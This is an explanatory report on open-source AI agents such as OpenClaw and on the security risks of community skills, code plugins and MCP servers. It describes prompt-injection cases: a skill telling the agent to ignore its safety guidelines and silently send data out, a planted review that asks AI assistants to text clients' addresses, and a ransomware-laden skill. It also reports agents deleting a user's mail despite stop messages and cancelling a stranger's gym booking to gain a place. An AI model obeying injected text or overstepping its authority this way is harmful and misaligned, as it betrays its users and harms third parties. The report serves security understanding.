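# Open-source development of AI agents and the risks of community plugins

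## What an open-source agent and a community plugin are

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. To book a dentist appointment, it might look up the practice, read the user's calendar, fill in a web form and check that a confirmation arrived. Some companies sell agents without publishing the code, while open-source developers publish theirs so that anyone can read, run and change it. Outsiders write add-ons for both kinds of agent, which connect the agent to a new service or give it a procedure to follow. The best-known open-source agent is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and communicates with them through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. Users can install add-ons for it from a public catalogue called ClawHub.

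### Model, harness and agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, whose output determines what the agent does next. On its own, a model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and memory and carries out its actions. OpenClaw is a harness, and VentureBeat called it one in the report on which Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) is based.

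The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and gives the input for it, such as a search query or a command. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a response without naming a tool.

How much an agent can do depends heavily on that list. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed OpenClaw on his blog since January, asked his installation what tools it had. It could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, manage background processes, search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. The shell probably matters more than all the rest. It accepts any command the user could type, so an agent with a shell can do nearly everything the user's account can do, even without a special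 tool for the task.

Problems can start in either the harness or the model. Willison reproduces a February post by Summer Yue, an AI researcher, who had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. That had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation (shorten it to fit what the model can take in at once), and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail. By her account, the original fault lay in how the harness handled memory, though it is less clear why the agent continued after she sent messages telling it to stop. In a case from August, an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found that an Australian gym's booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent removed the person at the head of the waiting list, which moved its own user from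 fourth place to third. In that case, the plan to send the web requests came from the model, and the harness only passed them on.

### A short history of OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison extracted the later names from the project's Git history: CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from January (at first in capitals), Moltbot from 27 January 2026, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and OpenClaw from 30 January. In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the company's continued support, according to Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.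 In July OpenClaw presented the foundation as a non-profit with a full-time team. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August and contained, by OpenClaw's count, over 16,000 pull requests. A pull request is a code change proposed by a contributor, which a maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes into the project, accepts or rejects. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added a way to discover installed skills, among other things. By late November the former core maintainer Vincent Koc was the foundation's chief architect, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). Steinberger was still at OpenAI in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026).

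### Three kinds of community plugin

A community plugin is an add-on that outsiders have written for an agent. It can be a skill, a code plugin or an MCP server, although in OpenClaw's own documentation "plugin" mostly means a code plugin. Each kind runs in a different place and with different permissions, which largely determines how much damage a bad one can do.

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the instructions when a task needs them. Anthropic designed the format for Claude, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. In December 2025 the company released Agent Skills as an open standard, so any developer can build a harness that reads the same folders. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)*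 lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw among the adopters.

The instructions in a skill become part of the text that the model reads, and the model follows them using the tools the harness already provides. The scripts in a skill are ordinary programs that the agent starts through its shell. Unless the user has set up a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach), the scripts run on the user's computer with the permissions of the user's account.

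Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on skills, offer a formal definition that brings out what a skill adds to a tool. They write a skill as

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where $C$ is an applicability condition: given what the agent observes and its current goal, it returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. The policy $\pi$ maps observations and the history so far to the next action, or to another skill. $T$ is the condition under which the procedure counts as finished, and $R$ is the interface for calling the skill: a name, parameters and return values. A tool is a single call with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. A skill may call several tools in order and carries its own conditions for starting and stopping.

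A SKILL.md folder fits this scheme loosely. The instructions and scripts correspond to $\pi$. No required field corresponds to $T$, so the model has to determine when the job is done. The definition allows this, since $C$ and $T$ may come from outside the skill. A short description in plain English serves as $C$. The skill's publisher writes this description and the model interprets it, so publishers have considerable influence over when agents use their skills.

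A code plugin is an add-on that runs as program code inside the harness. According to a July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, such a plugin runs without a sandbox in the same process as the Gateway, the harness's central program, and is trusted as much as OpenClaw's own code. It can register tools, network handlers and background services. It can also attach itself to hooks, which are points where the harness lets other code step in. One hook lets a plugin alter the prompt before the model receives it, and another lets it change which model answers. A malicious code plugin therefore lets an attacker run any code inside OpenClaw. The maintainers do not regard this as a bug. A security notice of 3 March 2026, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), classes code plugins as trusted code, and the copy in Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part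 of trusted plugin boundary* adds that they already have the same operating-system privileges as the OpenClaw process.

An allowlist setting restricts which code plugins OpenClaw may load. It matches plugins by identifier and does not check where the code came from. If the user enables a workspace plugin that has the same identifier as a bundled one, it replaces the bundled one. OpenClaw intends this for developers who want to test a patch.

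An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A calendar company might run one so that any compatible agent can look up and create appointments. The harness can start a local server as a separate process on the user's machine, where it has the same permissions as the user's account unless someone restricts it. A remote server runs on its operator's machine and can't directly access the user's files. It uses whatever the agent sends it and the access the user has granted, typically a login token for some account. In both cases, the server's replies are added to the text that the model reads.

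That last point applies to all three kinds. A model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text, and an attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. An attacker who uses a web page or MCP server has to trick the model into obeying such text. The publisher of a hostile skill has an easier task, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

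### From publication to a running script

Most arguments about checking plugins are about which step in the life of a skill should include the check. The account below describes those steps using OpenClaw's documentation as of May 2026. Version 2.0 has since changed much of the program, including how it handles skills.

To publish a skill, its author puts a name and description at the top of a SKILL.md file, adds any scripts and reference files to the folder, and uses a command-line program to upload it to ClawHub, a public registry where people publish and install plugins. Each skill's page shows the latest results from VirusTotal, from the ClawScan scanner and from static analysis, which inspects code without running it. A flagged skill is one that a scanner has marked as suspicious, which does not establish that it is harmful. Publishers who think the scanner is wrong can request another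 scan. A confirmed malicious skill is one that observed behaviour and human review have shown to be intentionally harmful. The number of flagged skills can differ greatly from the number confirmed malicious.

Installation takes one command. In the guide that OpenClawBot reposted for non-technical users, they search for something like "calendar", install the result and start a new session. The harness downloads the folder into the agent's workspace or, at the user's request, into a shared location that every agent on the machine can see. OpenClaw's built-in scanner for dangerous code checks the extra programs that a skill depends on when users install those through the harness, but it does not check the download of the skill folder. Users are supposed to do that themselves: "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Read them before enabling." If a skill in the workspace has the same name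 as one that came with OpenClaw, the agent uses the workspace copy, so a download can silently replace a bundled skill.

When a session starts, the harness filters the installed skills, dropping those that need a different operating system or a missing program, and puts a list of the remainder into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's messages. The list contains only each skill's name, description and location. OpenClaw gives the cost in characters as

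$$\text{total} = 195 + \sum_i (97 + n_i + d_i + l_i)$$

with $n_i$, $d_i$ and $l_i$ for the lengths of the three entries. Twenty skills with 190 characters of entries each would add 5,935 characters, or about 1,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), at OpenClaw's rough rate of four characters per token. That is cheap, which is the point of the design. It also means that a sentence or two from every publisher reaches the model in every session, whether or not the agent ever uses the skill. A publisher can opt out by marking a skill for manual use only.

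The agent reads a skill's full instructions later, if at all. Anthropic illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. When the user asks for help with a form, the model matches the request to the skill's description and uses a shell command to read SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, with directions for filling in forms, and the model opens it too. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. Because the agent reads only what it needs, a skill can contain practically unlimited material. But a reviewer has to read all of it, including files that an agent would rarely open.

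The agent may then run a script. The PDF skill includes a Python program that extracts the fields from a form. Claude can run the program without loading it into context, which Anthropic considers an advantage because it saves tokens and the result is the same each time. But a model can therefore run a program whose code it has never read, relying on the description in the instructions. Without a sandbox, the program can open any file the user can open. Passwords and access keys are a related concern. If the user has stored a key for a skill, OpenClaw places it in the host process while the agent works and removes it when the run ends.

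A skill can change after someone has read it, so reviewing one version does not cover later ones. Users can update all the skills in a workspace with a single command, and by default the harness watches skill folders and picks up changes to SKILL.md on the agent's next turn.

### Three things that "open" can mean

People call an agent "open" for at least three reasons. The harness code may be open, as OpenClaw's is, so anyone can read it, propose changes, or make a fork, which is a separate copy they can change independently. The model may have open weights, so anyone can download and alter its trained parameters. The plugin registry may also be open, so anyone can publish plugins in it.

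An agent can be open in some of these ways and closed in others. OpenClaw has open code and an open registry, but it very often runs on a closed model. The agent in the gym-booking case ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release. OpenClaw's setup program checks for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, keys to commercial models, and models on the user's own machine. The agent is open in all three ways only when it runs on a local open-weights model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has closed code and a closed model but accepts skills from anyone. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest, which is much the same as OpenClaw's advice. Both products read the same skill format, so a stranger's skill can end up in either.

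The combination of open code and a closed model has an odd side effect. Nobody can take OpenClaw's code away from its users, but a company can take away the model. According to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a look back from November 2026, users ran OpenClaw on subscriptions they already had until Anthropic barred the use of Claude ones. (The August announcement of version 2.0 lists Claude subscriptions again, so the terms seem to have shifted more than once.)

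Open code is also less useful than it seems if it is too long to read. In a February post that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he was wary of running OpenClaw but liked the look of NanoClaw, a smaller rival with a core of about 4,000 lines. He thought a person could keep that much code in their head and audit it.

The distinction matters for safety because safeguards, the measures that developers and users take to stop an agent from doing harm, are in different places. A model may be trained to refuse certain requests. A harness may ask for the user's approval before running a risky command, or confine the agent to a sandbox. A registry may scan uploads and remove bad ones. Open weights let people retrain the model to stop refusing, and open code lets them delete the approval step. An open registry instead brings in code and instructions from strangers, even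 for users who have never changed a safeguard and would not know how.

### Speed and risk

Supporters of open development hold that it makes agents improve faster. Critics hold that unchecked plugins make safeguards hard to maintain and enlarge the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system. Both claims could be true, or neither, so evidence for one, such as rapid progress or a malicious skill, does not count against the other.

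Rapid development and risk may come from different kinds of openness. If most of the improvement comes from pull requests to the harness, which a maintainer has to accept, and most of the danger comes from the plugin registry, a project could restrict its registry and lose little. If the agents are useful because of their plugins, the same restriction would make them much less useful. And if most of the progress comes from better closed models, users of unchecked plugins have been taking a risk for little benefit.

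Progress is measured as an average over many tasks, but a plugin may harm only the few people whose keys or money it takes. A skill that filled in every PDF form correctly but also sent a copy of each one to a stranger's server would get full marks on a test that only counts correct forms.

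## The case that open development improves agents faster

Peter Steinberger thinks openness quickly made OpenClaw safer. "Open is how we get to safe at all," he wrote in a spring 2026 post for OpenClaw, responding to people who had called the project insecure. The foundation that now runs the project made a broader claim in its July announcement, which described an "open source flywheel" in which large companies and universities build on a community project and contribute their improvements back. The foundation says Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers, Red Hat has a team that includes a core maintainer, and Microsoft, which built its Scout agents on OpenClaw, contributes changes to the shared code. Rivals Anthropic, Block and OpenAI also pooled work in December 2025, when each gave an agent project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. All these companies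 have something to sell, so their support is weak evidence for the argument, but they evidently expect outside contributions to be worth paying for.

The argument for open development is much older than AI agents. The programmer Eric Raymond made it about Linux in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), the economist Eric von Hippel made a related case for letting users design their own products. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, of Harvard Business School, explained in *Design Rules* (2000) why dividing a product into modules speeds up its development. Together, these books give four reasons to expect an open agent to improve faster: many people try variants at once, users solve problems that only they know about, everyone can reuse what one person has written, and anyone can find and fix a fault. An open project may benefit from only some of these.

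### Many people try variants at once

Nobody knows in advance which way of organising an agent's memory or wording a skill will work best. A company can have its staff try several, while an open project can let thousands of strangers experiment and keep whatever turns out best. Trying an idea has also become quicker. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Steinberger, who had spent 13 years on a company that made PDF software, built his first prototype in an hour.

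A simple model shows how much this could be worth. Let the quality of each attempt be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma m_n$$

where $m_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Suppose that versions of a skill complete 60% of a set of test tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 10 would complete about 68%, the best of 100 about 73% and the best of 1,000 about 76%. The contributors don't have to be any better than the company's staff. There only have to be more of them.

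The gain shrinks if the attempts resemble each other. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the best one's expected advantage falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sigma m_n$. With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand attempts do about as well as four independent ones. The gain also shrinks if reviewers can't reliably recognise the best attempt. If a reviewer's judgement correlates with true quality at $r$, their pick has an expected advantage of $r\sigma m_n$. At $r = 0.5$, a reviewer choosing among 1,000 attempts does about as well as a perfect judge choosing among a dozen. The table gives the expected advantage over an average attempt, in standard deviations.

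| Attempts | Independent attempts, perfect judge | Attempts correlated at 0.9, perfect judge | Independent attempts, judge with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.03 | 1.62 |

Contributions to OpenClaw may be too similar to one another, because many contributors have AI agents write their changes, and those agents probably run on the same few models. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Steinberger calls pull requests "prompt requests", and the maintainer Josh Lehman describes contributors who opened hundreds of them with automated "software factories". Some people copied other people's pull requests to earn a badge for merged changes. It is unclear how alike the rest are, but the number of pull requests surely overstates the number of independent attempts.

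Recognising a good attempt is hard too, and Steinberger nearly missed one early in OpenClaw's history. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls that someone sent him a pull request for Discord, a group-chat service, when the project was still a WhatsApp relay. He thought it did not fit at all, but after debating with himself he merged it. He then put his own agent on Discord, where people could watch it work and try to hack it, and they soon understood the project's appeal. A company with a product plan might well have turned the change down, and Steinberger might have done the same on another day.

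The maintainers now receive far more contributions than they can comfortably read. They ask contributors for screenshots and transcripts of their conversations with coding agents, as evidence that someone has tested the change and thought about it. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was five months old, Steinberger said human judgement was the bottleneck. He also warned that accepting contributions automatically can pull a product in conflicting directions, because each change may look sensible by itself.

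Even with independent attempts and a perfect judge, returns diminish. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7 and gives the judge ten times as much to read. A company whose staff made 100 attempts would therefore get more than three quarters of the advantage a community gets from 1,000.

Baldwin and Clark's work on modules suggests a way to get more out of the same effort. If a product consists of $j$ modules with fixed interfaces between them, people can experiment on each module separately and combine the winners. Suppose the modules contribute equally and independently to quality, so that each has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{j}$. Taking the best of $k$ attempts at every module gives an expected advantage of

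$$j \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{j}}\, m_k = \sqrt{j}\,\sigma m_k$$

which simplifies their own model, where designers can also keep the old module if no attempt beats it. With ten modules and ten attempts at each, the advantage is about 4.9 standard deviations. If a module takes a tenth of the work, the same effort would buy ten attempts at the whole product, and the best of those would be only about 1.5 above average.

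OpenClaw has moved in this direction. Steinberger explained in the talk that users can install or replace its memory, wiki and several other functions independently. This lets people experiment without first getting a change into the crowded core. But somebody has to define the interfaces and keep them stable, and the calculation holds only if the winning modules work together.

The argument also depends on bad attempts having no downside. That is roughly true of pull requests, which maintainers can reject, although they still have to read them. But in an open registry, people can install a bad plugin until somebody removes it.

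### Users solve problems only they know about

Von Hippel's argument starts from sticky information, his term for information that is hard to transfer from one person to another. Manufacturers know how to build things, but their users know what they need, and it can be easier for users to build something themselves than to explain it to the manufacturer. He pays particular attention to lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and expect to benefit a lot from meeting it. Lead users often build things for themselves that other people want later.

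A vet might have to report vaccinations in a format that only her regional authority uses. No company is likely to plan support for that format, but if her agent accepts skills, she can write down the procedure herself in an afternoon.

OpenClaw's maintainers describe contributors who began as users with a specific need. Brad Groux, a maintainer who calls himself "a Microsoft guy", started by asking whether there was a plugin for Microsoft Teams. Vincent Koc told GitHub that "a good proportion" of the merged pull requests from first-time contributors came from non-developers with a specific problem. They had an agent write the change, and maintainers helped them finish it. Steinberger designed OpenClaw so that the agent can find its own source code and documentation. A user who dislikes something can ask the agent to change it, as he explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Von Hippel thought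 that cheap design tools would let many more users innovate, and a coding agent is arguably the cheapest such tool so far.

Koc gave no figure, and maintainers may well remember successful contributions better than others. Still, users almost certainly know things about their own work that developers don't. A bigger problem for supporters of open code is that the vet only needs somewhere to add a skill. She does not need to see or change the harness, so Claude Code would work about as well for her as OpenClaw. Users need open code when they want something that no plugin can do.

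### One solution serves everyone

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one person's work can save many others from repeating it. Raymond built his mail program fetchmail on top of an existing one, and he thought that great programmers know what to reuse.

Sharing skills saves time, but a large part of the saving can come from not checking them. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill takes five hours to write and half an hour to find and install. If 200 people each write their own, they spend 1,000 hours. If one person writes it and the others install it, they spend about 105. OpenClaw advises people to read third-party skills before enabling them. If everyone who installs the skill spends two hours doing this, the total rises to about 500. One review that everybody trusted would add only two hours, although each update would need another.

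Reuse is difficult to measure in practice. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied 15 open-source agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Of about 12,600 code contributors, 590 had worked on frameworks from more than one organisation, and around 82.5% of those had contributed to LangChain, a general-purpose framework. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LangChain functions as shared infrastructure.

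That may well be right, but contributor overlap is only loosely related to reuse. LangChain had 5,362 contributors, over 40% of the total, so it would appear in many of these overlaps because of its size alone. Fewer than 5% of contributors contributed to more than one organisation. Developers can also build on LangChain without contributing to it, and the overlap figure misses this kind of reuse, which is the kind supporters have in mind.

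### Anyone can find and repair faults

Raymond's best-known claim is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He means that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon find almost any fault, and the fix will be obvious to someone, though not necessarily the same person. Raymond reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thought finding the fault was the harder part.

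Many people have looked for security flaws in OpenClaw. By OpenClaw's count, it received 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports of a critical flaw, they closed 95 as invalid. The real flaws they fixed included authentication bugs, ways around the sandbox and mistakes in how the harness handled approvals. Steinberger says the number of new reports then dropped significantly as the software became harder to attack.

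This experience almost reverses Torvalds's remark. AI tools can produce reports faster than maintainers can evaluate them, and people who can tell whether a report is right and fix the fault without breaking something else are scarce. Steinberger says that few reports came with a useful fix and that volunteers alone struggled to keep up. He credits engineers whom companies paid to help, particularly those from Nvidia. Curl, a much older open-source project, stopped paying for bug reports in January after receiving a flood of worthless ones.

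Steinberger's claim that openness made OpenClaw safer *quickly* implies a comparison, but he offers no closed agent as a reference. The 535 published advisories are evidence that outsiders found real faults, but also that OpenClaw had hundreds of them. Comparing advisory counts for open and closed agents would not settle which improve faster, because a company with closed code can fix some faults without telling anyone.

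Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone reviews it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, was in the public code for about two years before its disclosure in April 2014, even though much of the web relied on the library. OpenClaw's core gets attention partly because, as Steinberger says, finding a flaw in it is a career trophy, but reviewing an obscure skill with thirty users brings no such recognition.

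### Giving outsiders access or giving up control

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from handheld computers, the predecessors of smartphones. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), by the economist Kevin Boudreau, uses data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004 to compare how fast new devices appeared under two ways of opening a system. The owner can grant access, which lets other firms build devices around the system while the owner still decides how it develops, or the owner can give up some control over the system itself.

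Granting more access to independent hardware firms sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well sped up development further, but this additional effect was about ten times smaller.

Publishing a plugin interface and letting outsiders write for it is a form of access, while accepting strangers' changes to the harness and handing the project to a foundation is closer to giving up control. If Boudreau's result carries over to agents, most of the acceleration comes from the plugins. A closed product with a plugin system would then get most of the benefit without opening its code, and restricting plugins would limit the main source of faster development.

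The comparison is loose, though. Boudreau counted new devices, which doesn't measure their quality. The outsiders were hardware firms, while ClawHub accepts skills from individuals who may be unknown to anyone at OpenClaw. "Up to five times" is also the top of a range.

Boudreau's other work on the industry supports keeping some control. *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?* found that innovations affecting a whole system clearly benefited from tight, integrated control. An agent's approval mechanism is plausibly such an innovation, because every tool has to comply with it. He later reported in *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* that most successful platform owners opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the entire system. OpenClaw resembles them more than its talk of community might suggest. Anyone can copy the code, but Steinberger "keeps making the calls,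 especially the technical ones" in the official version, OpenClaw said in July.

### Crowded app markets

Outside developers can also hinder each other. In *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?*, Boudreau (2012) studied apps for eight leading handheld platforms between 1999 and 2004, when most sales went through one online shop, Handango. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data because a promising platform attracts more developers and might have had better apps anyway. Boudreau therefore used shifts in the labour market for programmers, which changed the number of app developers for reasons he assumed were unrelated to a platform's prospects.

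The variety of apps closely tracked the number of producers, largely because the producers had different specialties. Additional producers gave the makers of distinctive apps more incentive to invest, since a wider selection attracts more users to the platform, but gave the makers of close substitutes less. The second effect was stronger in these markets, so on average more producers meant weaker incentives to innovate. Later arrivals also made less compelling software than earlier ones. As a warning, Boudreau cites the crash of the home video game industry in 1983 and 1984, after hundreds of poor games had saturated the market.

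The best-of-many argument depends on newcomers being as good as the people already there, so the decline among later arrivals weakens it. Suppose the first 100 attempts come from the original distribution and the next 900 from people whose average is one standard deviation lower. The expected best then rises from 2.5 standard deviations above the original mean to only 2.6. With equally good newcomers, it would rise to 3.2.

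Supporters can use the same results in reply. More producers brought more variety, and Boudreau concluded that innovation came to depend more on diversity and experimentation across the whole population and less on exceptional efforts by individuals. Raymond and von Hippel thought it should work roughly this way. The weaker incentives mattered to people who hoped to sell their apps. The vet wrote her skill for her own use, so she does not care if forty other people have published similar ones.

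This answer seems to work well for writing new skills but less well for maintaining them. If the vet moves to another region, she has little reason to keep the old skill working for strangers, or to check whether someone else has got into her account and changed it.

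## The case that unaudited plugins make agents more dangerous

Some of the bluntest warnings about OpenClaw come from inside the project. Its documentation says that there is no "perfectly secure" setup. Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security adviser, tests companies' defences by trying to break in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and says he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his own business. Chang, Narajala and Habler, who research AI security at Cisco, quote the documentation's warning in a post that calls the agent groundbreaking in what it can do and "an absolute nightmare" for security.

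Some executives were just as wary. Jason Grad, chief executive of Massive, told his staff on 26 January 2026 to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The first wave of malicious skills reached ClawHub the next day. In March, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a Morgan Stanley audience that OpenClaw was innovative but he couldn't release it because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus". Three months later, Microsoft announced Scout, an agent built on OpenClaw (Barry 2026, *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'*).

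An executive at a data security firm told Barry that the reversal shows competitive pressure almost always wins. But Nadella may have objected only to OpenClaw in its default form. Heath (2026), in *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw*, reported from the launch that Microsoft gives each Scout agent its own managed identity and limits the agent's login credentials to the task. Microsoft also plans to contribute its security guardrails to the open project, according to Heath.

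Most of the security researchers in this debate sell protection against the dangers they describe, so their evidence needs a close look. Cisco used its post to introduce its own scanner for skills, and Microsoft recommends a Microsoft product for nearly every precaution in its advice on OpenClaw. The warnings from OpenClaw's documentation and its adviser are harder to discount, since they make the project look worse.

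### How a plugin gains power

A plugin can use nearly everything the agent can use. An assistant that handles appointments and correspondence has to be logged in to the user's calendar and email, and a hostile skill can then reach both. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, calls a compromised extension "delegated execution plus delegated authority" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes installing a skill as "basically installing privileged code". An attacker who obtains the agent's login tokens can also work through the same interfaces as the agent, so a company that watches for intruders would see its assistant sending emails and opening files as usual.

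The instructions in a skill can do harm without any malicious program. A skill for filing invoices could also direct the agent to email a copy of each one to an outside address "for backup". Every tool involved would be legitimate, and the instruction might be too if the address belonged to the user's accountant. Willison told the *New York Times* in February that people and other bots can coax agents into malicious behaviour because they communicate in plain English. Krebs on Security (2026) likewise says agents blur the line between data and code.

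Chang and colleagues tested this with a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which somebody had pushed to first place in the registry by faking its popularity. The skill's author had written instructions for the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and silently send data to a server the author controlled, without asking first. OpenClaw followed these instructions. Cisco's scanner produced nine findings for the skill, two of them critical. A test of one skill shows that an agent can follow such instructions, but not how often different models would refuse.

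According to Fortune (2026), a small mistake in permissions can also grow because OpenClaw decides when to use its skills and how to chain them together, whereas users of a normal app start each function themselves. A user might give a calendar skill permission to send invitations and never think about it again. Months later, the agent could use that skill to email forty people while trying to reschedule a meeting.

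Some plugins fetch text or programs from the internet each time they run. The publisher can change this material after users have installed the plugin, so even a careful review at installation would not reveal the change. The operator of a remote MCP server can always make such changes.

Removing a bad plugin may not undo its effects. OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions, and Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes how an instruction hidden in a forwarded message could still be in the agent's context a week later. A plugin can plant such instructions too. Microsoft says attackers often want a lasting change of settings, such as a new scheduled task or a tool with permanent approval. Some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker's server after the user had deleted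 the skill. Microsoft therefore advises people who insist on running OpenClaw to use a separate machine, create accounts only for the agent, and reinstall everything regularly.

### The consent gap

Users usually decide whether to trust a skill only once, when they install it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. Once approved, a skill can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

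In December 2025, the security research group Cato CTRL showed that a skill supposedly for making animated GIFs could silently download and run MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts the victim's files so that attackers can demand a ransom. A user who installed the skill had agreed to a GIF maker, but their approval wasn't limited to making GIFs, so it also covered the ransomware.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three groups whose skills can exploit the gap: malicious authors, attackers who take over a previously harmless skill, and careless developers. Researching the publisher helps against malicious authors but does little against the other two groups. If someone broke into the vet's account and changed her vaccination skill, her good reputation would make the attack more effective.

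Asking the user before every risky action offers limited protection, because people who see many such requests stop reading them. Security researchers call this consent fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and the user reads one request in ten but approves the rest unread, a harmful request has a 90% chance of being approved unread. Asking less often would probably make the user read more carefully, but the agent would then do more without approval. A harness can partly avoid this trade-off by asking only about rare, serious actions, such as sending money to a new recipient. This works only if the harness can identify those actions, and an action such as forwarding an invoice can be harmful without looking serious.

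### Three harmless plugins that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: reading private data, reading content that an attacker could have written, and sending information out. Each is useful, and different plugins can supply them.

Suppose the vet from the previous section has an agent with no tools except three plugins, all from honest publishers:

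| Plugin | What it does | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Client records | Looks up owners, addresses and animals | Private data |
| Review reader | Fetches new reviews of the practice from a public website | Untrusted content |
| Reminder sender | Texts owners before an appointment | A way to send data out |

An attacker posts a review praising the practice's care of a rabbit and ends it with a note asking any AI assistant that reads it to text a list of clients' addresses to a certain number. On Monday the vet asks her agent to summarise the weekend's reviews. The review reader passes the text to the model, which may treat the note as an instruction. If it does, it gets the addresses from the client records and sends them with the reminder sender, and all three plugins will have worked as their publishers designed them to.

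The attacker needs the review reader to reach the model, the records for something worth stealing, and the reminder sender to get the data out. Because the danger comes from the combination, a reviewer who examines each plugin separately would have no reason to reject any of them. Examining every combination isn't feasible, since the 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February allow about 3.9 billion sets of three. It would be much easier to label each plugin by whether it reads outside content, accesses private data or sends messages. The harness could then warn a user who was about to install the third kind.

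Willison says a model has "a very good chance" of obeying text like the attacker's, though its behaviour varies from one run to the next. He distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of such attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops each attempt independently with a probability of 0.95, an attacker who posts 50 reviews gets at least one past it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

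Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that recognises one version of a note may well recognise similar ones. A determined attacker would therefore vary the wording.

When researchers found such attacks in finished products like Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vendors usually blocked them quickly by closing the route through which data could leave. Willison argues that vendors can't do this for people who combine tools themselves, because no vendor knows the combination. He blames MCP in particular for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single plugin makes such an attack possible, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public messages, open private code and publish changes.

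This argument is sound, but plugins contribute less to the danger than they first seem to. A standard OpenClaw installation has built-in file, web and shell tools, so it already has all three ingredients if the disk holds anything private. The vet's plugins created the danger because her agent started with none of them. For a typical OpenClaw user, plugins mainly add more private data and more places where an attacker can leave a message.

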